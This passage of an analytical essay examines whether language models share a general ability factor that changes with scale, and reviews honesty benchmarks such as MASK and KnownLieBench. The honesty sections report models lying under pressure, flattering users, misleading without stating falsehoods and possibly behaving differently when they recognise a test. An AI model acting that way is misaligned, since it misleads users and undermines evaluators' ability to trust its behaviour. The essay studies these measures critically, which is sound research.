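| 0.64 and 0.48 (a drop like that in the Irish verbal split) | 287 |
| 0.64 and 0.60 (a drop like the Irish average) | about 3,700 |

A sample can therefore be large enough to detect range restriction but much too small to detect differentiation of the size found in people. These figures are for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error somewhat, but less than it would if the pairs were independent, because the scores for every pair come from the same models.

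Few existing collections have enough models to split into two groups by scale and compare. The 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed would make two groups of 78, which would give about a 70% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6 if every model were independent. Zhu's 96 complete rows would make two groups of 48, and the chance would fall to about 49%. The larger leaderboard in Cai and colleagues' study has 146 families, so taking one model from each would give 73 per group, but they counted a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of entries, but many of them are derived from a few base models.

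## What studies of language models have found about change with scale

No published study seems to have formally tested ability differentiation in language models, either by comparing factor loadings across groups of models or by letting the loadings vary with compute. A few studies have compared correlations across groups of models, and their results conflict. One found stronger correlations among larger models, and another found weaker correlations among newer ones. Both used so few models that chance and range restriction could explain the results.

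### Comparisons by model size

The evidence that correlations between abilities strengthen with scale comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (not the Zhu who wrote *One Capability or Many?*). They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Rephrased questions tested language understanding, questions padded with irrelevant detail tested problem solving, and questions with an extra wrong answer tested domain knowledge. Across all the models, scores for the three abilities correlated at 0.986 to 0.994.

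Zhu and colleagues then sorted eight models into three sizes and found higher correlations among the larger ones. They call this a "Matthew effect", a sociological term for the rich getting richer. But the group of small models had only two members, and the other groups had three each. With two models, a correlation is always 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points.

The paper's overall figures seem to count each model's scores on the two benchmarks as separate data points. This gives a few more points, but it also pushes every correlation towards 1, because all the models scored much higher on the science questions than on MMLU. With this method, the published scores give a correlation between language understanding and problem solving of about 0.994 in the middle group and 0.999 in the large one.

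Even that small gap probably comes from GPT-4-Turbo, which scored about 14 points higher than the other two models in the large group on MMLU language understanding. The three models in the middle group were within seven points of each other. On MMLU alone, the middle group's correlation is 0.985, and the large group has about six times as much variance. By the range-restriction formula, that extra variance would raise the correlation from 0.985 to about 0.997 without any change in structure. The sizes of the "large" models are also uncertain, because they were commercial models whose developers did not publish parameter counts.

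Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, come closer to directly comparing models by size. They collected scores for more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. They then grouped the benchmarks by how similarly models ranked on them, separately for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and for those with 10 to 20 billion. The groupings differed, and the researchers conclude that abilities emerge and disappear as models grow.

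Among the 52 models in the smaller class, six exam benchmarks formed one cluster, while three summarisation benchmarks fell into three different clusters. One test of common sense about social situations correlated only 0.2 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests.

Finding different clusters in small and large models is weak evidence that abilities regroup with size, though some regrouping is reasonable to expect. Clustering nearly always gives somewhat different results in two samples, even from the same population. There are 52 models in the small size class and only about thirty in all the larger sizes. In a sample of thirty, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.19, so benchmarks could easily change clusters by chance. A better check would be to split the 52 small models at random many times and count how often the clusters in the two parts differ as much as those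 in the two size classes.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

The evidence for weakening is more detailed, but it concerns release dates rather than size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analyses use the 22 models that have scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A second set of benchmarks adds GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which leaves 19 models with complete scores.

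Krakauer divided the 22 models into four periods and computed the principal components of the four benchmarks for each period. The last column of the table corrects an error in the published eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
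| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer interprets the table as showing that the general factor grew stronger while every laboratory was building bigger models in much the same way, until it explained nearly all the variance. It weakened, and a second factor started to appear, after developers began to specialise and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

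### An error in the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks should add up to 4, so the first period's second eigenvalue of 1.24 would be 31% of the total. Together with the first component's 79%, that makes 110%.

The cause is a mismatch between two ways of computing a variance. The standardising step divides by the number of models, $n$, and the correlation step divides by $n-1$. Every benchmark therefore correlates with itself at $n/(n-1)$ instead of 1, and the eigenvalues of $K$ benchmarks add up to

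$$K \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

With four benchmarks and three models, the eigenvalues sum to 6 instead of 4. Multiplying each one by $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of models, corrects this. The paper's appendix gives the corrected values for the two middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42. The percentages in the table are right because the error inflates each eigenvalue and the total by the same factor.

Krakauer points out that the second eigenvalue is above 1, the cutoff in Kaiser's rule, in the first and last periods. After the correction, it is below the cutoff in the first period. It is still above it in the last, but the rule means little with only four models. Four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and these must add up to 4. They therefore average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue above 1 is not unusual.

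The first component's share has the same problem. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would still explain, on average, about 60% of the variance among four models and about 70% among three. The 64% in the last period is therefore about what chance would produce, and the 79% in the first is not much higher. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models to confirm a second factor.

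### Why the pooled figure stays above 90%

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recomputed the components at each step. The first component always explained at least 90% of the variance, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This result and the table's, where the share falls to 64%, can both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other.

The growing sample mixes old models with much better new ones. Suppose release date accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in each benchmark, and that benchmarks correlate at $r_0$ once the effect of date is removed. The correlation in the whole sample is then

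$$r = s + (1-s)\,r_0$$

Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.75 among the four benchmarks after removing a straight-line time trend. If date accounts for 64% of the variance, the whole-sample correlation is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.91. With four benchmarks, the first component would then explain 93% of the variance, which matches the reported figure. The 64% is plausible, since the trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks.

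The general factor could therefore weaken considerably among models of the same age without changing the pooled figure much. If $r_0$ dropped from 0.75 to 0.43 for every model in the sample, the first component would still explain about 85% of the variance. Only four of the 22 models belong to the last period, so a drop in that period has a much smaller effect.

Removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 93% to 81% on four benchmarks and from 90% to 77% on five. The drop on five benchmarks corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, which is the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. Zhu's adjustment for release date, on a different leaderboard, had a similar but much less certain effect.

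Which figure to use depends on the purpose. For choosing between models released at about the same time, the figure that excludes the trend is more useful, because the pooled figure mostly reflects newer models outperforming older ones.

### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

The case that the first component weakened depends on the two middle periods, because the first and last are too small to use. Between those two periods, the component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 80% on four benchmarks and from 92% to 77% on five. In each case, only one component was significant in Krakauer's permutation test, a form of parallel analysis.

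The drop could easily be chance. For a single pair of benchmarks, Fisher's test comparing a correlation of 0.90 across eight models with one of 0.73 across seven gives z = 0.8, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take about 56 independent models in each period.

Krakauer reports a significant change in early 2024 (p = 0.004), using a statistic that detects shifts in the sequence of pooled results. But each result in that sequence shares all but one of its models with the next, so the values drift slowly even when nothing has changed. The significance test shuffles the values as if they were independent, which makes slow drift look like a break. The paper mentions the overlap as a caveat.

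Krakauer argues that the drop, if it is real, must reflect diverging model designs, because models released within six months of each other show almost no time trend. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months. MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year, or 37 points over the earlier period and 17 over the later one. The earlier period also included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 complete models, and Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest of its time.

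The later models probably differed less in ability, and this range restriction could explain the whole fall in correlations. If the standard deviation of general ability were 55% of what it had been, correlations would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 without any change in loadings. Ceiling effects may also have contributed, since the average score rose from 59% to 80%.

Krakauer considers a rotation of the first component the most important result. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark sample changed the component's direction by 6.4 degrees, whereas no step with four benchmarks changed it by more than 0.57 degrees. But the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.994, so capability scores computed before and after the change would rank models almost identically.

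The paper also says that general ability has become less tied to programming, because HumanEval's weight on the first component dropped from about 0.5 to 0.20. But the first figure comes from a set of four benchmarks and the second from a set of six, for which only nine models had complete scores. On the five-benchmark set, HumanEval's weight was still 0.45, so the choice of benchmarks and models explains the difference better than a change over time does.

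### Reasoning and execution clusters

To look for narrower abilities, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, forming a "reasoning" cluster, and GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53, forming an "execution" cluster. Most of the other correlations were negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The average correlation over all ten pairs was −0.24.

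Krakauer takes the negative correlations to mean that models trade one skill for another once general ability is set aside. But subtracting the first component produces negative correlations by itself. When all the benchmarks have equal weights, as they nearly do here, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark needs negative ones elsewhere. For $K$ benchmarks with equally variable remainders, the average correlation is then exactly

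$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five benchmarks, this is −0.25, almost the same as the reported average. The negative correlations are therefore no evidence of trade-offs in general.

The clusters are more believable because their positive correlations are far above −0.25. They also appear when only the time trend is removed, which does not force any correlation to be negative. GSM8K and HumanEval then correlate at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47.

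It is less clear that the clusters represent two kinds of thinking. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier pair, and strong models had nearly solved both while their scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond still differed. Tests can cluster simply because they are similarly difficult. The reasoning cluster was also unstable. Its remaining correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, though each figure comes from only seven models.

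### Models released in 2026

Krakauer's data end in 2025, and even the newest models in them often lack scores on the older benchmarks. Evidence on models released in 2026 is scarce. In a July 2026 leaderboard analysis, Zhu found one dominant factor but did not compare models by size.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested 29 models on 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They conclude that the exam measures a single general reasoning factor and that separate scores for mathematics or biology add little.

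Their headline figure is an omega of 0.998, where 1 would mean a perfectly one-dimensional test. The formula they used is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \left(1-\lambda_j^2\right)}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the loading of question $j$ on the general factor. The formula contains no narrower factors, so it assumes the conclusion. It also approaches 1 whenever there are many questions. If all 428 questions had a loading of only 0.3, so that the factor explained 9% of the variance in each, omega would still be about 0.98.

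Better evidence is that, once the general factor was removed, questions from the same subject correlated about as strongly as questions from different subjects, with averages of −0.462 and −0.466. Such negative values are odd, however, and suggest that the statistical model greatly overestimated how strongly questions correlate. Ability estimates from single subjects correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with the overall estimate, which includes the same questions.

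Sharma and colleagues did not compare weaker with stronger models, so their study cannot show whether the factor changes. That would be hard to test with this exam, because its questions distinguish best between models near the top of the range where most of the sample lies, and much less well among the few strongest. For 85 of the original 513 questions, no model gave a correct answer. In a group of only the strongest models, scores would therefore be noisier and correlate less, even if the structure of abilities had not changed. The study also dropped eight models, many of them reasoning models, because they had too many missing answers.

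### Scale, release date and training method

None of this evidence isolates the effect of scale, because Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, and the newer models differ from the older ones in training method as well as size. Studies of how single abilities grow provide better evidence on the effects of size and training method.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured abilities without using correlations between models. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on each, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on each demand is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions where no other demand was rated higher. Each model's ability profile is calculated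 from its own answers, so adding other models to the sample does not change it.

In a study of 15 models, knowledge mostly rose with model size. Quantitative and logical reasoning improved with chain-of-thought training, which teaches models to reason step by step before answering. Models also got better at identifying relevant information and understanding other people's minds with this training, though only about 300 questions tested their understanding of other minds. The gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

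Overall accuracy on the same questions shows how far training method can outweigh size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained to reason step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | yes | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | no | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | yes | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | no | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | no | 68.3% |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model beat a model more than twelve times its size. But the DeepSeek models in the table learned from the outputs of a much larger model, a process called distillation, so their results depend partly on scale.

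A sample that mixes models with and without reasoning training could easily produce separate factors for knowledge and reasoning. If most of the reasoning models were also recent, the second factor would seem to emerge over time, much as Krakauer describes, and if most were also large, it would seem to emerge with scale. An analyst can check by fitting the factors separately to each group. In the supplement to the later version of their study, published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues think that Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one general factor most likely because they sampled different models.

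Model size seems to affect some abilities more than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in models' recall of facts, but only about 50% in their linguistic competence. Recall also rose about twice as fast with size as linguistic competence did. The mix of model sizes in a sample will therefore affect which factors emerge, even when every loading is the same in small and large models.

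According to the supplement, the gains from size also shrink in both the Llama and the DeepSeek family, where going from the second-largest to the largest model brought smaller improvements than earlier steps on nearly all 18 scales. If this holds more widely, the largest models built to the same recipe will be similar in ability, and this restricted range will lower the correlations between their benchmark scores.

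Size and date each account for part of the general factor. The factor shrank but remained when Kearns removed the effect of size and when Krakauer removed the time trend, so neither alone fully explains it. Neither study removed both effects or held training method constant. No study has tested whether the factor's loadings change with scale among models of the same age and training method.

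## Choosing a measure of honesty

To find out where honesty loads, an analyst needs an honesty score for each model as well as its capability scores. Several kinds of benchmark could supply one, but a model can score higher on most of them just by knowing more, which is the problem described earlier for truthfulness.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Can knowledge alone raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
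| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions | Yes |
| Factual questions with the option to decline | Answer correctly or say "I don't know" | Yes, if correct answers earn marks; only indirectly for the hallucination rate |
| Calibration | State a confidence that matches how often it is right | Yes, if the model is overconfident |
| Sycophancy tests | Keep its answer when the user prefers another | Yes on factual questions, not directly on matters of opinion |
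| Lying under pressure | Say what it believes when it has a reason not to | Not directly, and knowledge can lower the score |

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A model that has learned from human writing may repeat the misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

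TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes even when the model knows the answer. Because a model could get full marks for truthfulness by refusing every question, TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately. In 2021 the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

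The largest models generally did worst on TruthfulQA in 2021, but the most capable ones now tend to do best. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, explains that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". It adds that if every developer trained its models to be equally truthful, most of the remaining differences in score would come from knowledge. TruthfulQA could therefore become a worse measure of truthfulness as developers make progress on it.

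In the multiple-choice version, true and false answers also differ in style. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. *Judging by the Cover*, from September 2026, describes a simple classifier that told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, using six such features but not the questions. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the worst pairs left 476 of 790 pairs and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.915), so the flaw probably matters less for comparing models than for interpreting a single score.

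### Factual questions with the option to decline

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. A grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and did not attempt the other 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt the other 35%.

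These are very different ways of handling ignorance, but the benchmark's combined score, the F-score, is similar for both (38.4% and 35.0%). With $n$ questions, $c$ correct answers and $i$ incorrect ones, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + c + i}$$

An extra guess raises this score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore have gained by guessing whenever it had more than a 17.5% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest discouraging such guesses by deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

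*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) uses such a penalty. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, over 6,000 questions. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which gives an index of about −6. If it had answered 39% correctly, as GPT-5 did, with the same hallucination rate, its index would have been about +23, so knowledge alone can raise the index a great deal. GPT-5 itself scored about −10 because its hallucination rate was 81%.

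The hallucination rate is a better measure of restraint, and it can vary widely among models with similar knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects satisfactorily, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, mostly because Llama declined to answer more often. Knowledge can still affect the rate indirectly. As a model learns more, the questions it still can't answer are harder, and it may guess on them more or less often than it did before.

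Restraint is not quite honesty, though, because a model can be sincerely wrong, and it can say "I don't know" when it does know.

### Calibration and sycophancy

A well-calibrated model is right 75% of the time when it claims 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right.

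Because models are overconfident, learning more can improve their calibration. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% but it is right 40% of the time, the gap is 50 points. More training that raised its accuracy to 80% would shrink the gap to 10 points, even if its stated confidence stayed at 90% for every answer. Comparing stated confidence with how often the model repeats an answer, instead of how often it is right, would come closer to measuring honesty, since repetition is some evidence of belief.

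Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the usual test, the user states an opinion or briefly describes themselves, then asks a question. The score is how often the answer shifts towards the user's presumed view. Ren and colleagues, who built the MASK benchmark, cite tests by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences.

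Knowing more facts directly helps a model keep its answer under pressure on factual questions, but not on political or philosophical ones. Suppose a model keeps its answer when it is sure and changes it when it is unsure and a user disagrees. If it is sure about half the questions, it changes its answer on 50% of them. If it learns enough to be sure about 80%, it changes its answer on only 20%, even though it is no more willing to contradict users. An analyst can reduce this effect by scoring only questions that the model repeatedly answers the same way without pressure. Even then, a changed answer may not be dishonest, because a user's opinion can be a reason to change one's mind.

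### How MASK measures lying

MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs instead of the facts. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts those beliefs and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They published 1,000 of the benchmark's 1,500 examples and held back 500 to check whether developers were training on the public ones.

Each example in *MASK* centres on a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", and includes the correct value. It also has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false, and usually a set of neutral questions. One example concerns a man who submitted fraudulent requests for absentee ballots. The neutral questions ask whether he did it, what the model thinks of the case, and whether the accusations are just political attacks. The pressure prompt gives the model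 the role of his communications officer, whose job is to protect his reputation.

The test then has four steps:

1. The tester puts the direct neutral question three times, and adds two indirect ones if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. The tester gives the same model the pressure prompt in a separate conversation.
3. A judge model reads each reply and works out what value, if any, it gives to the proposition.
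4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the correct value, which gives accuracy.

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Evasive replies and missing beliefs do not count as lies. According to Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, the prompt supplies the relevant facts in 27% of the examples. These examples need no neutral questions, since every model is assumed to believe the facts in its prompt.

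Ren and colleagues left out direct instructions to lie, obvious fiction and claims of new evidence that might change a model's mind, and their test does not count lies of omission. To check the judge, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched the automatic labels 83.6% of the time. GPT-4o lied in about 67% of the cases where it took a clear position, so always admitting to a lie would have matched about 67% of those labels, which makes the 83.6% less impressive.

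The paper reports testing 30 models, but its full table lists 32. Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest most often, on 47.6%, and lied on 26.6%. Across the 27 models in the scaling analysis, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Both correlations come from the same examples, so a difference in topics cannot explain their opposite signs.

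### More beliefs, more chances to lie

Another explanation is that small models often have no stable belief to contradict. The share of lies is a product of two things:

$$P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{lie} \mid \text{belief})$$

Suppose model A has a belief on 60% of the examples and lies on 30% of all examples, while model B has a belief on 90% and lies on 40.5%. A looks more honest on the MASK score, at 70% against 59.5%. But A lies on 50% of the examples where it has a belief (30/60), compared with 45% for B (40.5/90).

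Ren and colleagues checked for this problem in an appendix, where they dropped the examples on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened but did not disappear. They also tried a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying on an example if it lies in any of ten attempts. That measure had no correlation with compute when they dropped the no-belief examples.

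Their scores for Llama models show how much the choice of measure matters. The last column includes only replies that were either lies or openly honest.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |

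Between the 1B and 70B models, the percentage of lies more than tripled, but the share of clear answers that were lies rose only from 49% to 62%. Across all 32 models, accuracy correlates −0.70 with the MASK honesty score and −0.54 with the honest share of clear answers. So the fact that more knowledgeable models hold more beliefs explains part of the negative relation, but probably not all of it.

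Dropping the no-belief examples can distort comparisons because each model is then scored on a different set. Suppose A and B each lie on half of the examples on which both have a belief, and B lies on 35% of its other examples. B's overall rate is still 45%, so it looks more honest than A even though they lie equally often on the examples they share. The fairest comparison uses only the examples on which every model has a belief. That leaves fewer examples, and including a very small model could eliminate most of them.

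### How to count evasion

Llama 3.1 405B was about as accurate as the 70B version (72.1% against 73.8%), so it presumably had about as many beliefs. Its much larger share of "neither" replies is therefore probably mostly evasion. It lied less than the 70B model but was also openly honest less often, so whether it counts as more honest depends on how honesty is scored.

The MASK score does not penalize evasion, so a model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%, but it would score 0% if only openly honest replies counted. Evasion can be a polite refusal to mislead, or it can leave out a fact the listener needs, and MASK does not distinguish between the two. An analyst should therefore record lies, honest replies, evasions and missing beliefs separately, and check whether honesty's loading depends on how they are combined.

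Published scores with the same name may also use different formulas. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, defines the MASK honesty score as the percentage of honest replies, not as 100% minus the percentage of lies. Its discussion uses a normalised score that leaves out examples where the model's knowledge could not be identified. Scores from that report and from Ren and colleagues' table should not be put in the same column.

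### Role-play and models that recognise a test

A reply that counts as a lie in MASK may be role-play. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss an example in which the model plays a secret service agent and the president questions it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also narrated its posture and expression, as in a novel. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying, and Smith et al. doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone.

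They also asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger, newer models mostly found the MASK prompts implausible, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B found them much more plausible. Nearly all the models found the MASK prompts less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

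The ability to recognise a test probably rises with general ability, which could distort honesty's loading. More capable models may lie more often because they recognise the fiction and play along, or less often because they recognise a test and behave well for it. In either case, honesty would load on general ability even if willingness to deceive were unrelated to it. Asking a model directly draws its attention to the question, so these answers do not prove that it noticed anything while replying to the pressure prompt.

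One option is to count role-played falsehoods as lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this by defining a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says in its default assistant role, whatever character it is playing. This makes labelling easier, but it measures whether a model stays truthful in character, not whether it is willing to deceive.

MASK can also miss deception. In another example, a visitor to a church asked whether the staff knew about a rodent infestation. The model admitted that they knew, but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. It passed because the proposition being tested was only about whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues found that MASK's labels generally had low agreement with those of a judge that read the whole conversation. They think this matters less for comparing models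 than for labelling single replies. That is true if MASK misses the same share of deception in every model, but more capable models may be better at misleading people without contradicting the proposition.

### Newer tests of lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which uses a different denominator. The model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as airline refunds or debt collection, with access to the company's policy and the customer's record. Before each conversation, a neutral question tests whether the model can work out what the customer is owed, and the denominator includes only the cases where it can. Because the facts are in the record, a model that remembers more about the world gets few extra chances to lie.

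The benchmark also separates lying without being asked from lying on request. In one setting, the model learns only that the company would profit from denying the claim. In the other, it is instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The percentages below are for customers who start out suspicious.

| Model | Lies with only an incentive | Lies when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
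| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

A model that lies when told to is partly obeying, which may depend on how well it follows instructions. A setting that gives the model an incentive to lie, but no instruction to, is therefore the better measure of its propensity to lie. MASK mixes the two settings to some extent, because some of its examples ask the model to produce disinformation or continue a false draft.

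KnownLieBench has two drawbacks for factor analysis, though. Six of its 18 models lied in under 4% of the incentive-only cases, and a floor effect like this can weaken the test's correlations with other scores. Each setting has only 64 cases in which the customer is owed something, so a lie rate of 33% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

A test also needs to make lying worthwhile. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised someone whose interests differed from their own. Reasoning models could work out the strategically vague messages that game theory recommends, but sending them left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions. Because honesty was usually also the better strategy, the models' reluctance to be vague is little evidence of what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

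### How reliable the scores are

The choice of examples adds little error to MASK scores. With 1,500 examples and a lie rate of 37%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Lie rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points across models, so this error accounts for only about 1% of the variance between them.

Behaviour on any one example is much less stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples in a single attempt, but on 42.1% at least once in ten attempts. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reduces this noise by asking for each statement and each belief three times and taking the majority. It also checks the judge against a second model, which agreed on 89.5% of 210 replies. In eleven of the disagreements, the true version of a fact was confused with the false one, so small differences in lie rates may come from the judge.

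Repeating a test does not help if the test itself pushes models towards an answer. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had one model, GLM-5.2, play a text adventure and decide when to declare its quest finished or impossible. Across 40 games with only those two verdicts available, it chose one of them 38 times. When Bronder added the verdict "incomplete" to the same games, the model chose one of the original two 7 times. In another comparison, adding one sentence explaining how to win cut false verdicts from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. The effects may differ in size on other tests, since this was a single model in an artificial game, but they are large enough that an analyst should give every model the same prompts, answer options and judge before comparing honesty scores.

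## Measuring how strongly honesty and safety scores load on general ability

Honesty's loading on general ability is essentially the correlation between honesty scores and capability scores across models. Interpreting this correlation is harder than computing it, because changing the scoring rule or the set of models can make a strong correlation disappear or reverse its sign.

### The procedure

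1. Compute each model's capability score from capability benchmarks alone, as its position on their first principal component.
2. Orient every safety score so that higher means safer. For example, replace the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail, and a lie rate with 100% minus that rate.
3. Correlate each safety score with the capability score across models, and calculate an interval around the result.
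4. Estimate how reliable both scores are, and correct the correlation for noise.
5. Repeat the calculation within each developer's models, and again leaving out one developer at a time.

The core of this method comes from *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, who call the result a "capabilities correlation". They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, so one extreme model cannot dominate the result. Capability scores for their chat models ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85.

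Safety tests have to stay out of the capability score because they can change what it measures. Take the three invented benchmarks from earlier, whose first component has a variance of 2.28. Suppose an analyst adds three tests of refusing harmful requests, which correlate 0.8 with one another and not at all with the benchmarks. The refusal tests' component has a larger variance, 2.6, so it becomes the first component of the whole set. The capability score would then rank models purely by how often they refuse, and each refusal test would appear to load 0.93 on general ability.

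A plain average has a milder version of the same problem. A safety test unrelated to all three benchmarks would still correlate 0.36 with the average of the four scores, because that average includes the safety score.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In a side analysis of 18 models, they computed the components of two knowledge tests and three safety scores together. The safety score from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, loaded in the opposite direction to the other four scores. When they left out Meta's models, it loaded weakly in the same direction as the others. They drew no conclusions about underlying factors from this analysis, which seems right.

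Which tests count as capability tests is partly a matter of judgement. In the preprint of their study, Ren and colleagues treat GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. In the conference version, they include it in the capability score.

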